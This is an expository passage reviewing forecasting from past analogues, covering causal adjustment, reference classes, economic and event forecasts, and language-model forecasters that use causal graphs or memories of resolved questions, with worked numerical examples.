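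This ranking fits the condition on the estimated effect. Project size has a strong and consistent effect on effort, so correcting for it is usually more accurate than making no correction. Most of these datasets have fewer than 100 projects, too few to estimate the effects of many features reliably. Plain averaging beat the learned corrections because they had too little data, as when eight slopes were estimated from nine neighbours.

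Such rankings can depend heavily on the test. Azzeh found the genetic algorithm the most accurate technique on average, but used two measures of relative error that other researchers consider biased. The algorithm did poorly in the later study, which tuned it to minimise absolute error. Neural networks did poorly in both studies, although Phannachitta and colleagues used Azzeh's settings and say that these may not be the best.

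Forecasting each project from all the others also leaks information, since some of those cases finished after the project being forecast began. If companies became more productive over time, this would make the estimates look more accurate than they should. The techniques produce a single estimate of hours, so the comparison doesn't show whether adjustment improves calibration.

### Transferring one event to a new forecast

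A forecaster may know that a hurricane is about to hit oil refineries without knowing how far production will fall or how long it will take to recover. Sridhar, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Event Signature Transfer*, estimate this from a single past event. Their method, EST, goes through these steps:

1. The program fits a trend and a repeating seasonal pattern to the past series up to the start of the event.
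2. It extends that pattern through the event and subtracts it from what happened. The difference is the *signature* of the event.
3. A foundation model forecasts the target series as though nothing unusual were coming.
4. The program applies the signature to that forecast. The analyst sets its strength, delay and duration.

For most series the program works with logarithms, so the signature is a proportional change. The formula for each point of the forecast range is then:

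adjusted value = original value × exp(w × r)

Here r is the signature at that moment and w is its strength. Suppose traffic at one port fell to 600 containers a day during a strike when its usual pattern implied 1,000, so the signature is ln 0.6. If the forecast for another port is 2,000 containers, with a range from 1,800 to 2,200, a strength of 1 lowers it to 1,200, with a range from 1,080 to 1,320. A strength of 0.5 gives a central forecast of about 1,550.

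Sridhar and colleagues tested EST on 12 real events with the foundation model Chronos-2 and compared it with *raw replay*, which rescales the past series to the target's latest value and repeats it, including its trend and season. The table shows how much each method reduced the error of the original forecast. The error measure scores the whole forecast range, and negative numbers mean the forecast got worse.

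| Past event and target | Raw replay | EST |
|---|---|---|
| Refinery use: Hurricane Ike (2008), Hurricane Harvey (2017) | −140% | +70% |
| Petrol prices: Hurricane Katrina (2005), Hurricane Harvey (2017) | +80% | +89% |
| Mumbai monsoon rain: 2022, 2024 | −479% | +45% |
| Michigan unemployment claims: car workers' strikes of 2019 and 2023 | +12% | +22% |
| Air pollution from Los Angeles fireworks: 2023, 2024 | +66% | +62% |

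EST beat raw replay in 11 of the 12 episodes. The exception was the fireworks episode, which recurs on the same holiday every year and had little background trend to remove. Subtracting the background is sound in principle, because the trend before Hurricane Ike has no bearing on how refineries will recover from Harvey.

The size of the advantage is much less informative, because the researchers chose the settings for each episode after seeing the outcome. At a strength of zero, EST leaves the original forecast unchanged, so an analyst who knows the outcome can always avoid doing worse than the original forecast. Replay had adjustable delay and duration but no strength setting, so it could do worse. EST's extra setting may explain part of the gap for refineries and the monsoon. Some of the target events also happened before the foundation models' training data ended.

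The Michigan episode suggests what could happen without hindsight. The first saved version of the transfer made the forecast 7.8% worse, and the 22% improvement came from settings chosen later. The car workers' union struck General Motors in a single concentrated walkout in 2019 but staged its 2023 strikes step by step, so claims followed a different timetable. An analyst in September 2023 could have known that the strikes would unfold differently, but would still have had to guess the right delay and duration.

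Sridhar and colleagues say that EST neither identifies the right analogue in advance nor estimates how likely a scenario is. The forecast range doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because the signature moves every point of the range together whether the analogue is well or badly chosen. They suggest setting the strength according to confidence in the analogue, for instance 0.3 for one that is plausible but uncertain. This resembles the partial correction for an uncertain mediator effect, but they warn that nobody has tested a rule for turning similarity into strength.

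They also compare adjusting one case with copying one case, and don't test the average of several adjusted signatures, which the arithmetic above favours whenever individual events vary a lot.

### Using the 1970s to forecast inflation in 2021

US consumer prices rose at an average annual rate of 6.93% in 2021, far more than forecasters had expected. In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) asks whether forecasters could have anticipated this from the oil shocks of the 1970s. The baseline is a standard statistical model that forecasts each month's inflation from the previous month's value and forecast error. With data from 1960 to December 2020, it predicts an average of 3.52% for 2021.

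Stevanović makes four historical corrections to this forecast. The first adds the model's month-by-month errors in forecasting the year from February 1978. This *intercept correction* resembles EST in that it adds an unexpected past change to an ordinary forecast. The second adds the average error of forecasts starting in the 96 months from 1973 to 1980. The third re-estimates the whole model using only data from those years. The fourth, *kernel weighting*, uses all the data but gives more weight to months when oil prices were growing at a rate similar to that of December 2020.

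The table gives the average forecast for the year, and also the average size of the monthly errors, calculated from the monthly forecasts that Stevanović reports:

| Method | Forecast for 2021 | Average monthly error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.52% | 3.5 points |
| Errors from 1978–79 | 6.83% | 2.8 points |
| Average error from 1973–80 | 5.00% | 2.6 points |
| Model re-estimated on 1973–80 | 6.19% | 2.1 points |
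| Kernel weighting | 7.82% | 1.9 points |

All four corrections beat the original forecast, but methods that adapt to recent data did not. A model that can switch between low and high inflation averaged 3.29%, and five machine-learning models with 128 economic variables averaged 3.00%. Their data had included almost nothing but low inflation for decades, and the recent data available in December 2020 included no high inflation.

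The intercept correction from a single year came closest on the annual average but had the largest monthly errors of the four methods. It predicted 4.75% for June, when the actual rate was 10.11%, and 8.28% for August, when it was 3.41%. These errors happened to cancel over the year. The other three methods draw on many months and had smaller monthly errors, as one would expect if a single year's errors are mostly noise.

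The 1970s data change the forecast because they raise the long-run level to which the model's forecasts return. That level is about 3.5% in the original model, about 8% with parameters from 1973 to 1980, and about 14% with kernel weighting, which is why kernel weighting overshoots. Kernel weighting also has an effective sample of only about 33 months.

Stevanović repeated the exercise on eight other price indices. On the reported averages, the re-estimated model came closest for five of them, kernel weighting for two and the 1978–79 correction for one. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, kernel weighting predicted 2.21%, almost the same as the uncorrected model, but the actual figure was 5.34%. Similar growth in oil prices was evidently a poor guide to prices that exclude energy. All eight comparisons cover the same year and the same shock, so they are not independent tests.

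Hindsight is still a problem here, though a smaller one than for EST. Stevanović reports using the 1970s as a reference in a forecast made in May 2021, before most forecasters had raised theirs. But the paper justifies the choice of 1978–79 by its resemblance to early 2021, and the forecasts are supposed to use only information up to December 2020. Other reference periods give broadly similar results, and 34 of the 56 tested for the re-estimated model gave forecasts between 5.5% and 8.5%. When Stevanović applied the method to the inflation surge of 1979, the forecast was within half a point of the outcome. Both tests concern years when inflation surged. A fuller test would include years when oil prices or shortages resembled those of the 1970s but inflation stayed low, since the same corrections would have made those forecasts worse.

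The corrected forecasts also depend on the analogy being right. If a forecaster in December 2020 had given a repeat of the 1970s a 30% chance, the expected inflation rate would have been 0.3 × 6.19% + 0.7 × 3.52%, or 4.3%. None of the four methods estimates that probability. It would naturally come from a base rate for such shocks, but Stevanović considers the 1970s essentially the only precedent in the postwar US record.

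## Adjusting a past case by causal reasoning

The correction for the missing mediator assumed that mediation triples the odds of an early end. A company would usually estimate this effect by comparing past strikes with and without a mediator. That comparison overstates the effect if mediators tend to join strikes that were going to end early anyway.

Suppose a national register lists 100 dock strikes, 80 over pay and 20 over job cuts. Pay disputes are easier to settle, and the mediation service accepts only those:

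| Dispute | Mediator | Strikes | Ended within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Yes | 60 | 45 (75%) |
| Pay | No | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| Job cuts | No | 20 | 5 (25%) |

Of the 60 strikes with a mediator, 75% ended in time, compared with 50% of the 40 without one. The odds of ending in time are 3 with a mediator and 1 without, so mediation seems to triple them. But pay disputes ended in time equally often with and without a mediator, so mediators made no difference in this register. The type of dispute is a *confounder* because it affects both whether a mediator joins and how long the strike lasts.

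Suppose the company's new strike is over pay and has no mediator because the service has lost its funding. Correcting the pooled 70% for the missing mediator lowers it to about 50%, but the true probability is 75%. The expected Brier score is 0.25 with the correction and 0.19 without it.

### When a correlation is enough

The 50% figure would be right if the service were working normally and the company didn't know what the dispute was about. The absence of a mediator would then suggest that the dispute may be over job cuts, and half of unmediated strikes end in time. The company wouldn't need to know why unmediated strikes last longer, as long as mediators still joined strikes in the way they did when the register was compiled. For the same reason, correcting a software estimate for project size works without a theory of how size creates effort.

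A correlation is not enough when something changes how the feature arises, such as the loss of funding, or when the company wants to know what its own action would achieve. For example, a company that asked for a mediator because mediated strikes are shorter would gain nothing if mediation were not the reason they are shorter.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal reasoning, writes the two quantities differently. P(early end | no mediator) is the share among strikes that happened to have no mediator, which is 50%. P(early end | do(no mediator)) is the share if somebody removed the mediators from all strikes. To calculate it, the forecaster takes the rate for unmediated strikes within each type of dispute and weights it by how common that type is:

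0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%

This equals the overall rate in the register, as it should if mediators have no effect. The same calculation is impossible for do(mediator), because the register has no mediated strikes over job cuts from which to estimate what a mediator would do.

### What a causal adjustment needs

To adjust a past strike for a missing mediator, a forecaster has to:

1. Draw a graph of what drives the length of a strike, with an arrow from each cause to its effects.
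2. Find out which of those causes differ between the past strike and the new one.
3. Estimate the effect of each difference while holding the confounders fixed.
4. Check that the effect would be the same size in the new strike.

In the graph for the register, arrows run from the type of dispute to the presence of a mediator and to the length of the strike, so a forecaster should compare mediated and unmediated strikes only within one type. The graph also helps the forecaster avoid counting an effect twice. If mediators shorten strikes by narrowing the pay gap, the forecast for a new strike with no mediator and a wide gap needs one correction for the whole path. Correcting for the mediator and again for the gap would overestimate the strike's length.

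The last step is the subject of *transportability*, a theory by Pearl and Elias Bareinboim about when an effect measured in one population holds in another. They mark on the graph which parts may work differently in the two populations, and derive from it whether the effect carries over and what correction it needs. In the simplest case only the mix of cases differs:

effect in the new population = Σ (effect among cases of type z) × (share of type z in the new population)

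Suppose a randomised trial abroad found that mediators raised the share of pay disputes ending in time by 20 percentage points and made no difference to disputes over job cuts. If three quarters of strikes abroad are over pay, the average effect there is 15 points. In a country where one quarter are over pay, it is 5 points. A forecaster should use 20 for a single pay dispute and 0 for one over job cuts, so the average of 15 that the trial would probably publish is wrong for every individual strike in either country. If foreign mediators can impose a settlement and local ones can only give advice, reweighting by type of dispute will not help, because the effects themselves are different.

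Even a forecaster who has the mediator's effect right must decide how much of the old case to keep. The company's closest analogue lasted 11 days, and correcting for its mediator gives 16, an estimate of how long that strike would have lasted without one. Suppose comparable mediated strikes last 13 days on average. Then 16 days is also the best forecast for the new strike only if whatever made the old strike two days shorter than average will recur. If that was luck, the forecast should be 18 days, the average for mediated strikes plus the five-day correction. If half of the difference came from something lasting, such as a cooperative union branch that is also leading the new strike, the forecast should be 17.

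A single analogue therefore adds information only through things that it shares with the target and that the forecaster has not already measured.

### Experts who list their analogies

The best-known test of analogies in human forecasting involves no causal adjustment. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions the parties made in eight conflicts. In the structured procedure, each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each one is to the target, and matches its outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, so the expert never makes a final judgement.

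Experts without the procedure were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Experts who used it were right 46% of the time, and those who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Working together did not improve accuracy.

The 60% is weaker evidence for the method than the 46%, because experts with several analogies and first-hand experience may already have known more about such conflicts. The improvement from 32% to 46% could come from recalling more cases or from not leaving the last step to the experts, and the comparison doesn't separate the two. The sample of eight conflicts is also small. Because Green and Armstrong scored forecasts as right or wrong, their figures don't measure calibration.

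### One familiar case or a whole class

McKinsey's *Taking the “outside view”*, an article for executives, reports that the head of a major film studio said a revenue forecast usually used one comparable film, and two at most. By the earlier arithmetic for pooling, averaging 40 equally comparable films instead of copying one would reduce the typical error by about 28%.

*Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two studies with business data. In the first, on private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies did better than a few analogies familiar to the decision maker. In the second, on film revenues, a reference class weighted by similarity beat regression models. Lovallo describes the film study in a McKinsey interview, *How to take the ‘outside view’*. People rated how similar each new film was to 40 others after seeing only a poster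 and a one- or two-line description of the new film. This is the weighted pooling described earlier, with human ratings in place of a calculated distance.

These results favour pooling cases over relying on a favourite analogue. They don't show whether pooling beats carefully adjusting a past case, because people in the first study chose the familiar analogies from memory, and the second study compared pooling with a regression that used no individual cases. The film result shows that people's rough sense of similarity can contain information that a regression on recorded features misses.

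The McKinsey article describes a similar exercise at a private-equity company. A group worked through the milestones of a current investment and forecast a median return of about 50%. The group then compared the investment with categories of similar ones, and its forecast was more than double the return on the closest category. The article doesn't give the eventual return, so we can't tell which forecast was right. Still, it is hard to see what causal story would justify doubling the average return of the most similar deals.

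Building a reference class can be quick. According to the same article, Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, assembled 53 counterinsurgency campaigns resembling the war in Iraq, with their strategies and outcomes, in little more than 36 hours.

### Training forecasters and correcting budgets

The Good Judgment Project, a team in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, taught volunteers a ten-part checklist that began with looking for comparison classes. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. That would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.178 and 0.188.

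It is unknown how much of the gain came from comparison classes. The probability training also covered averaging several estimates, extrapolating trends and avoiding overconfidence, and Chang and colleagues leave the question of which parts helped to later work. Collins explains in *Better forecasting* that other volunteers learned to reason through scenarios instead. They identified drivers, questioned assumptions and considered best and worst cases, which is closer to causal reasoning. Comparing the two groups would only test one bundle of advice against another, and neither group worked from a shared set of past cases.

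Reference classes have been most useful in practice for planning. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed *reference class forecasting* for estimates that tend to be too optimistic. The method adjusts the planners' own estimate by how wrong similar estimates have been. Collins, in *The outside view*, describes Flyvbjerg's 2008 catalogue of planning mistakes in IT and infrastructure. Suppose planners estimate that a tunnel will cost £400 million. Of 20 comparable tunnels, half overran their estimates by 30% or more, and 16 overran by no more than 55%. Adding 30% gives a corrected forecast of £520 million, and adding 55% gives a budget of £620 million, which has an 80% chance of being enough.

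This resembles adding a solar wind model's past errors to its latest prediction. The correction doesn't require knowing whether the overruns came from bad geology, changes of plan or wishful thinking, but it does assume that today's planners are as optimistic as those in the reference class. If they learn that somebody will add 55% to their figures, they may change the figures, and the old overruns would then be a poor guide. Whether this purely statistical method still works therefore depends on a causal fact, how planners respond to the correction.

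### Cases that fit no class

Defenders of causal reasoning reply that a reference class can be too crude for an unusual case. Someone who understands how a particular leader thinks may predict that leader's decisions better than a base rate for all leaders in similar crises, most of whom think differently.

Suppose all ten strikes in the company's case base ended because ships could not unload and the port was losing money every day, but the new strike is at a port where automatic cranes keep working. The company then needs structurally similar cases, which may come from another industry.

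Strikes by technicians at automated warehouses, or by staff whose managers can cover for them, might show what happens when a walkout doesn't stop the work. The forecaster uses causal reasoning to choose these cases, but still bases the estimate on their outcomes. The McKinsey article argues that even groundbreaking innovations have a reference class. Its example is the record company EMI, which began selling medical scanners in the 1970s with little experience of selling medical equipment and lost out to rivals with better distribution. EMI might have seen this risk by looking at companies that had entered unfamiliar markets, since it would have found very few past cases of medical scanners.

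That example relies on hindsight, since several classes would have been defensible at the time and the article uses the one that fits the outcome. According to the article, the correct reference class can reduce estimation errors by 70%, but a forecaster rarely knows beforehand which class is correct. The human studies above mostly cover films, investments and building projects, which have many similar past cases, so they are weaker evidence about events with few precedents, such as the inflation surge of 2021.

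### Asking language models for base rates and causes

A prompt can tell a language model to start from a base rate or to reason about causes. The first experiment in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* tested 37 prompts and a plain control on 100 questions with answers due in December 2024, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

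The table shows the change in Brier score compared with the control, where negative numbers are improvements. The main analysis accounted for differences in question difficulty and differences between models. A simpler analysis treated every forecast as independent.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base rate first, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
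| Several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Analogical reasoning | −0.002 | −0.007 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

None of the improvements in the main analysis was statistically significant after correction for the number of prompts. In the simpler analysis, the two prompts about frequencies were significantly better than the control, but the analogical and counterfactual prompts were not. The simpler analysis overstates significance because four models answering the same question do not provide four independent tests. The main analysis has a standard error of about 0.0055 for each prompt, so it could easily miss an improvement of 0.01. Frequency prompts are ahead of causal ones in both columns, but the differences could be due to chance.

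The harm from the Bayesian reasoning prompt is much clearer (p < 0.001 in the main analysis). *Bayesian reasoning* starts from a prior probability and updates it for each piece of evidence, so it should resemble adjusting a base rate. Forecasts under this prompt were on average 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. The models probably treated weak evidence as strong and adjusted their forecasts too much.

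A second experiment, which added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, found something similar. One prompt, written by experienced human forecasters, asked the model to name two or three related statements, give new odds for the event if each statement is true, and then settle on final odds. This prompt worsened the Brier score by 0.023. Combining the base-rate prompt with step-by-step reasoning changed the score by 0.000. Two of the prompts that asked for explicit updating were among the worst in the study. Current models reason at length without such instructions and might handle them better, but that needs a new test.

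### Adding up causal chains

A system can also build the causal graph outside the model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHAIN*, do this for yes-or-no questions:

1. A language model reads a collection of documents and extracts causal links. Each link states that one thing causes, enables or prevents another, and has a strength between 0 and 1.
2. For a new question, the program finds chains of up to four links that end at the event in question, using only evidence from before the forecast date.
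3. It multiplies the strengths along each chain, and reduces them for evidence that is old or causally remote.
4. It sorts the chains into those for and those against the event. If two chains on the same side share more than half of their links, it drops the weaker one.
5. It combines the chains on each side with a formula called *noisy-OR*, then sets the two sides against each other to get a causal probability.
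6. It blends this with the probability that a language model gives after reading material from the graph. The causal part has a weight of at most 60%.

Noisy-OR treats each chain as a separate possible cause, which has probability Φᵢ of bringing the event about by itself. The event fails to happen only if every chain fails:

p = 1 − Π(1 − Φᵢ)

Three causal chains, each with a probability of 0.25, give the event a probability of 1 − 0.75³, or 0.58. With 39 such chains, the probability is 1 − 0.75³⁹, or 0.99999. The formula is right, and the event almost certain, if the chains are independent.

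Chains that come from news coverage overlap. Suppose ten chains start from different events but end with the same link, which has a strength of 0.25, and all the earlier links are certain. The forecast event then has a probability of 0.25, because only the shared link is uncertain, but noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 0.94. The filter in the fourth step misses this overlap, because two chains of two links that share a link have only one of their three distinct links in common.

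Noisy-OR also uses the strengths as probabilities, but they are the language model's ratings of how directly a text supports a causal link. The extraction prompt specifies that these ratings are not forecast probabilities.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about whether IBM would launch an AI product, Sovereign Core, by the end of February 2026. The program kept 39 chains, 34 for the launch and 5 against, and the causal probability was 0.99999. If all 39 had a strength of 0.25, the formula would give 0.9998, even with the five opposing chains. The language model's own estimate was 0.60, and the blend was 0.6 × 0.99999 + 0.4 × 0.60, or 0.84. IBM did launch the product, so the forecast scored 0.026. If it had not, the score would have been 0.71. The final forecast was a sensible 84% mostly because the causal probability's weight was limited to 60%, since no forecaster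 should be 99.999% sure of a product launch on such evidence.

### What the causal links contribute

The overall results are better than the arithmetic suggests. Liu and colleagues tested CHAIN on eight sets of 128 questions with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all now old or small models. Averaged over the 24 combinations, asking the model directly gave a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than always forecasting 50%, while CHAIN scored 0.202. Calibration error fell from 0.168 to 0.085. In Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score, reliability improved by 0.031 and resolution by 0.019, so CHAIN also separated likely events from unlikely ones better. The best simple recalibration, which moves every forecast towards or away from 50% by one fitted factor, had a Brier score of 0.237.

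With 128 questions in ten evenly filled bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a calibration error of about 0.09 by chance. Small differences in calibration between methods therefore mean little here, and some of CHAIN's wins are by a hundredth of a percentage point.

Removing or damaging parts of the system gives a better idea of what the causal links contribute. These Brier scores are averages over the eight sets of questions with DeepSeek-V3:

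| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Language model without the graph | 0.235 |
| Full CHAIN | 0.199 |
| Fixed weight for blending | 0.202 |
| Without noisy-OR | 0.208 |
| Without weighting evidence by age and causal distance | 0.212 |
| Link strengths shuffled at random | 0.199 |
| All causal links reversed | 0.219 |

Shuffling the strengths among the links made almost no difference. The system evidently uses the graph mainly to tell which way the reported causes point, not how strong they are. A causal adjustment like the one in the mediator example depends on the size of the effect, so CHAIN's success doesn't show that language models can estimate effect sizes.

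Reversing every link, so that causes became effects, cut the full system's gain over the language model without the graph from 0.036 to 0.016. The remaining gain probably comes from the retrieved material that the model reads before forecasting. For 49% of the questions, the program found no usable chain and relied on the language model's estimate.

Better documents also narrowed CHAIN's lead over other retrieval methods. When Liu and colleagues gave all methods small collections of documents about the subject of the questions, CHAIN scored 0.226 and the best competing method 0.230. CHAIN's calibration error was still clearly lower, at 0.082 against 0.122.

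### The comparison that is missing

CHAIN's chains are claims about the target and its surroundings, not past cases with known outcomes, so the system neither pools nor adjusts cases. No published experiment appears to have adjusted a retrieved case by explicit causal reasoning and compared the resulting forecast's score with that of a forecast pooled from the same cases.

The closest tests compare pooling similar cases with methods other than causal reasoning. Easton, Kapons and colleagues, in *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, match a company's recent earnings history to those of comparable companies and forecast from what those companies earned next. This method beat popular regression models, a forecast of unchanged earnings, and more complicated nearest-neighbour models. The result supports simple pooling where there are many companies to match, but none of the other methods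 involved reasoning about why a particular company differs from its neighbours.

A direct test of causal adjustment against pooling would need many questions. In the prompt experiment, the change in a single forecast's Brier score when the prompt changed had a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the difference in score between causal adjustment and pooling varied as much, detecting an average advantage of 0.01 would take roughly 950 independent questions. Some of them would have to involve a changed cause, like the mediation service that lost its funding, because an ordinary correlational correction could do just as well on the others.

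## Language-model forecasters that reuse resolved questions

A language-model forecaster builds up a case base as the questions it answers resolve. Each case contains the question, the model's reasoning, its forecast and the outcome. Most forecasters ignore these cases when they answer a new question, and search only for news about that question.

The 2024 system of Halawi and colleagues reused resolved questions. On 914 test questions, it had a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd and 0.208 for the best of 14 language models without access to news. Combining its forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone, but the difference is no larger than the standard errors.

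Halawi and colleagues' system used resolved questions only in training. They had a model answer old questions, kept the answers that beat the crowd, and trained a new model on them. *Forecast-Dojo* describes a newer version of this idea, in which a small Qwen model learns from a larger model's research on 1,028 resolved events. Training lowered the small model's Brier score from 0.924 to 0.749 on the 0-to-2 scale, only slightly better than the 0.771 it would have scored by giving every possible answer the same probability. The trained model also made 3.7 tool calls per forecast instead of 1.4, and may mainly have learned to do more research. With either method, nobody can look up which old questions influenced a new forecast.

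Other systems keep a *memory*, a store of text that grows as the forecaster works and that the model reads before each new forecast.

### Cases, lessons and notes

Researchers use "memory" for very different kinds of text. If the shipping company's forecaster has already answered questions about dock strikes, its memory could hold any of these:

| Content of the memory | Example |
|---|---|
| Whole cases | "Will the strike at port A end within 14 days?" Forecast: 60%. Outcome: yes, on day 11. |
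| Lessons | In port strikes, check whether a mediator has joined the talks, and don't go above 90% because of rumours of a deal. |
| Notes on the target | The union rejected Tuesday's offer and votes again on Friday. Latest forecast: 45%. |

The company can pool only whole cases. A lesson is more like a rule for adjustment, because it identifies a difference that matters and sometimes the direction of its effect. But it leaves out the cases behind it, so nobody can count them or check the rule against them. Notes on the target save the model from repeating its research but involve no past cases. An improvement from "memory" may therefore not come from similar past cases.

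Whole cases taken from resolved questions can also give a badly wrong base rate. Halawi and colleagues point out that a question about whether an event will happen by a deadline can resolve early only if the event happens. Suppose 100 questions ask whether a strike will end within 60 days. Eighty strikes end in time, 50 of them in the first month. After that month, 50 questions have resolved, all as yes, so the base rate among resolved questions is 100%. To get the correct 80%, a forecaster has to leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already resolved.

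### How ForecastCompass writes its lessons

ForecastCompass, the system of Chang and colleagues, keeps lessons sorted by type of question. It works in four steps:

1. A language model assigns the new question to a subcategory, such as the winner of a team sports match or whether a commodity price will pass a threshold by a given date.
2. The program fetches the memory for that subcategory. One part lists predictive factors, each with the evidence to check, common mistakes and the factor's usual effect on the forecast. The other part contains rules for turning evidence into probabilities.
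3. The model lists up to five factors that matter for this question, without searching. It then searches the web and gives its probabilities, using the rules as a checklist.
4. Once the question has resolved, the model analyses it again with the later evidence. It compares this analysis with the original one to find factors it missed, evidence that misled it, and places where it was too confident or too cautious. It then combines these findings across all the questions in the subcategory and rewrites the memory.

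The memory for commodity prices, for example, includes the rule that shrinking inventories make a high price more likely. Another rule is to estimate one distribution for the price and use it to calculate the probability of passing each threshold. A forecaster that follows this rule cannot give petrol a higher chance of passing $3.10 than of passing $3.00.

When the model rewrites the memory, it must leave out individual outcomes, exact dates and conclusions about particular people or companies. This reduces the risk that the memory leaks an answer, but it also removes the numbers needed to calculate a base rate. The sports memory includes an instruction to consider base rates but contains no base rates.

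### Lessons compared with whole cases

Chang and colleagues tested ForecastCompass on Prophet Arena and FutureX, two benchmarks that keep adding questions about real events. They compared it with several general-purpose memory systems that used the same forecasting prompt and also learned from newly resolved questions each week. One of them, A-MEM, stores each resolved question whole, with the model's reasoning, its forecast and the outcome, and puts the most similar ones into the prompt. Another, Mem0, extracts short passages from the same records. The table shows averages over four weeks with GPT-5-mini:

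| Memory | Prophet Arena: Brier score | Prophet Arena: ECE | FutureX: Brier score | FutureX: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150 | 0.114 | 0.241 | 0.263 |
| Mem0 | 0.149 | 0.101 | 0.197 | 0.217 |
| A-MEM | 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.194 | 0.208 |
| ForecastCompass without weekly updates | 0.083 | 0.089 | 0.203 | 0.219 |
| ForecastCompass | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.187 | 0.195 |

These Brier scores use a scale from 0 to 2, so they are not comparable with those of Halawi and colleagues. The ECE here compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right.

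On Prophet Arena, using whole past cases lowered the Brier score by 27%, and using lessons from them halved it. The 95% intervals for the two don't overlap, so the lessons were clearly better there. Most of their benefit came from the first batch of resolved questions, since the version that never updated its memory had a Brier score of 0.083.

On FutureX, the advantage of lessons over whole cases is small and may not exist. Chang and colleagues used the first of the four weeks to choose how many times to revise the memory, so that week isn't a fair test. Over the other three weeks, ForecastCompass averages 0.175 and A-MEM 0.179, compared with 0.218 for no memory. The advantage is larger on Prophet Arena, at 0.078 against 0.107.

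Retrieving whole cases didn't help the other model in the study, Gemini-2.5-Flash. It scored 0.204 on Prophet Arena and 0.269 on FutureX with A-MEM, compared with 0.202 and 0.266 without memory. ForecastCompass improved these scores to 0.118 and 0.216. A small model may have difficulty identifying what a few past cases have in common while researching a new question, and ForecastCompass does this beforehand.

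These results compare written lessons with raw records but do not test pooling. A-MEM gives the model similar cases to interpret, but no version in the study counted how those cases ended.

### How far the gain carries over

The size of the improvement depends heavily on how many times Chang and colleagues revised the memory. In the first week on Prophet Arena, GPT-5-mini scored 0.130 without memory, 0.135 with one round of revision, 0.114 with two, 0.064 with three and 0.087 with four. The researchers chose three rounds. On FutureX, two rounds worked best in the first week. Later, the best number of rounds on a held-out part of one week was not the best for the following week, which Chang and colleagues attribute to changes in the mix of topics.

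The six later weeks of FutureX are better evidence because the settings were already fixed. Over those weeks, the average Brier score was 0.196 with ForecastCompass and 0.227 without memory, and ECE was 0.161 with ForecastCompass and 0.218 without memory. This test left out A-MEM, so it adds no evidence on how lessons compare with whole cases. In the original FutureX weeks, the 95% interval for the improvement in Brier score was 0.002 to 0.044, which includes gains too small to matter.

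Chang and colleagues also let GPT-5-mini forecast the Prophet Arena questions with access to information from after the questions resolved. It scored 0.109, worse than ForecastCompass without that access. They suggest that hindsight makes the model overconfident, but a forecaster that can look up the answer should score close to zero. GPT-5-mini evidently often failed to find the answer or to use it, and ForecastCompass draws its lessons from retrospective analyses of this kind.

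The questions may also be more repetitive than a company's would be. The Prophet Arena categories include eight subcategories about how many games a team will win in a season. On FutureX, the number of subcategories rose only from 46 to 53 between the sixth and tenth weeks, so most later questions were of a type the system had already seen. Lessons are most useful when questions repeat in this way. A forecaster given its first question about a dock strike would find no relevant memory, or would have to borrow lessons from another kind of dispute.

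Both models in the study are small versions from 2025. Memory built with one also helped the other, so the lessons aren't specific to one model. But many of the lessons are general advice, such as not counting reprints of the same news story as independent evidence, and a stronger model may already follow it. The study also doesn't test statistical recalibration of the memoryless forecasts, which would be a less compute-intensive way to fix overconfidence.

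### Learning only from mistakes

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Live-Evo*, describe a system that measures whether its lessons help. For each question, the program searches the stored lessons and ranks them by

score = weight × similarity

Every lesson starts with a weight of 1. Similarity is the highest cosine similarity between the lesson and any of the search queries that the model writes. The program takes up to five lessons, and the model condenses them into a guideline of three to five points. It then makes one forecast with the guideline and another without it. After the question resolves, the program updates each lesson it used:

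new weight = old weight + (Brier score without the guideline − Brier score with it)

If the score is 0.30 without the guideline and 0.10 with it, the guideline's weight rises from 1 to 1.2. A guideline with a similarity of 0.6 ranks as 0.72 next time instead of 0.60.

New lessons come only from the worst 30% of forecasts. The model writes down what went wrong, answers the same question again with the new lesson in its prompt, and keeps the lesson if the score improves enough.

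This selection can produce false lessons. Suppose bookmakers give the favourite a 65% chance in each of 100 matches, and the favourite wins 65 of them, so the odds are perfectly calibrated. A forecaster that copies the odds makes its 30 worst forecasts in matches that the favourite lost. If it learns only from those, all its new lessons will be about trusting the odds too much. The second attempt doesn't expose the mistake, because a lesson written after an upset will usually improve the forecast of that same upset.

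The weights can correct a false lesson, but slowly. If the lesson moves the forecast for the favourite from 65% to 50%, each use lowers its weight by about 0.02 on average, while chance moves it up or down by about 0.14. After ten uses, the average fall is 0.23 and the typical random variation is 0.45. Many false lessons would therefore still have a weight above 1.

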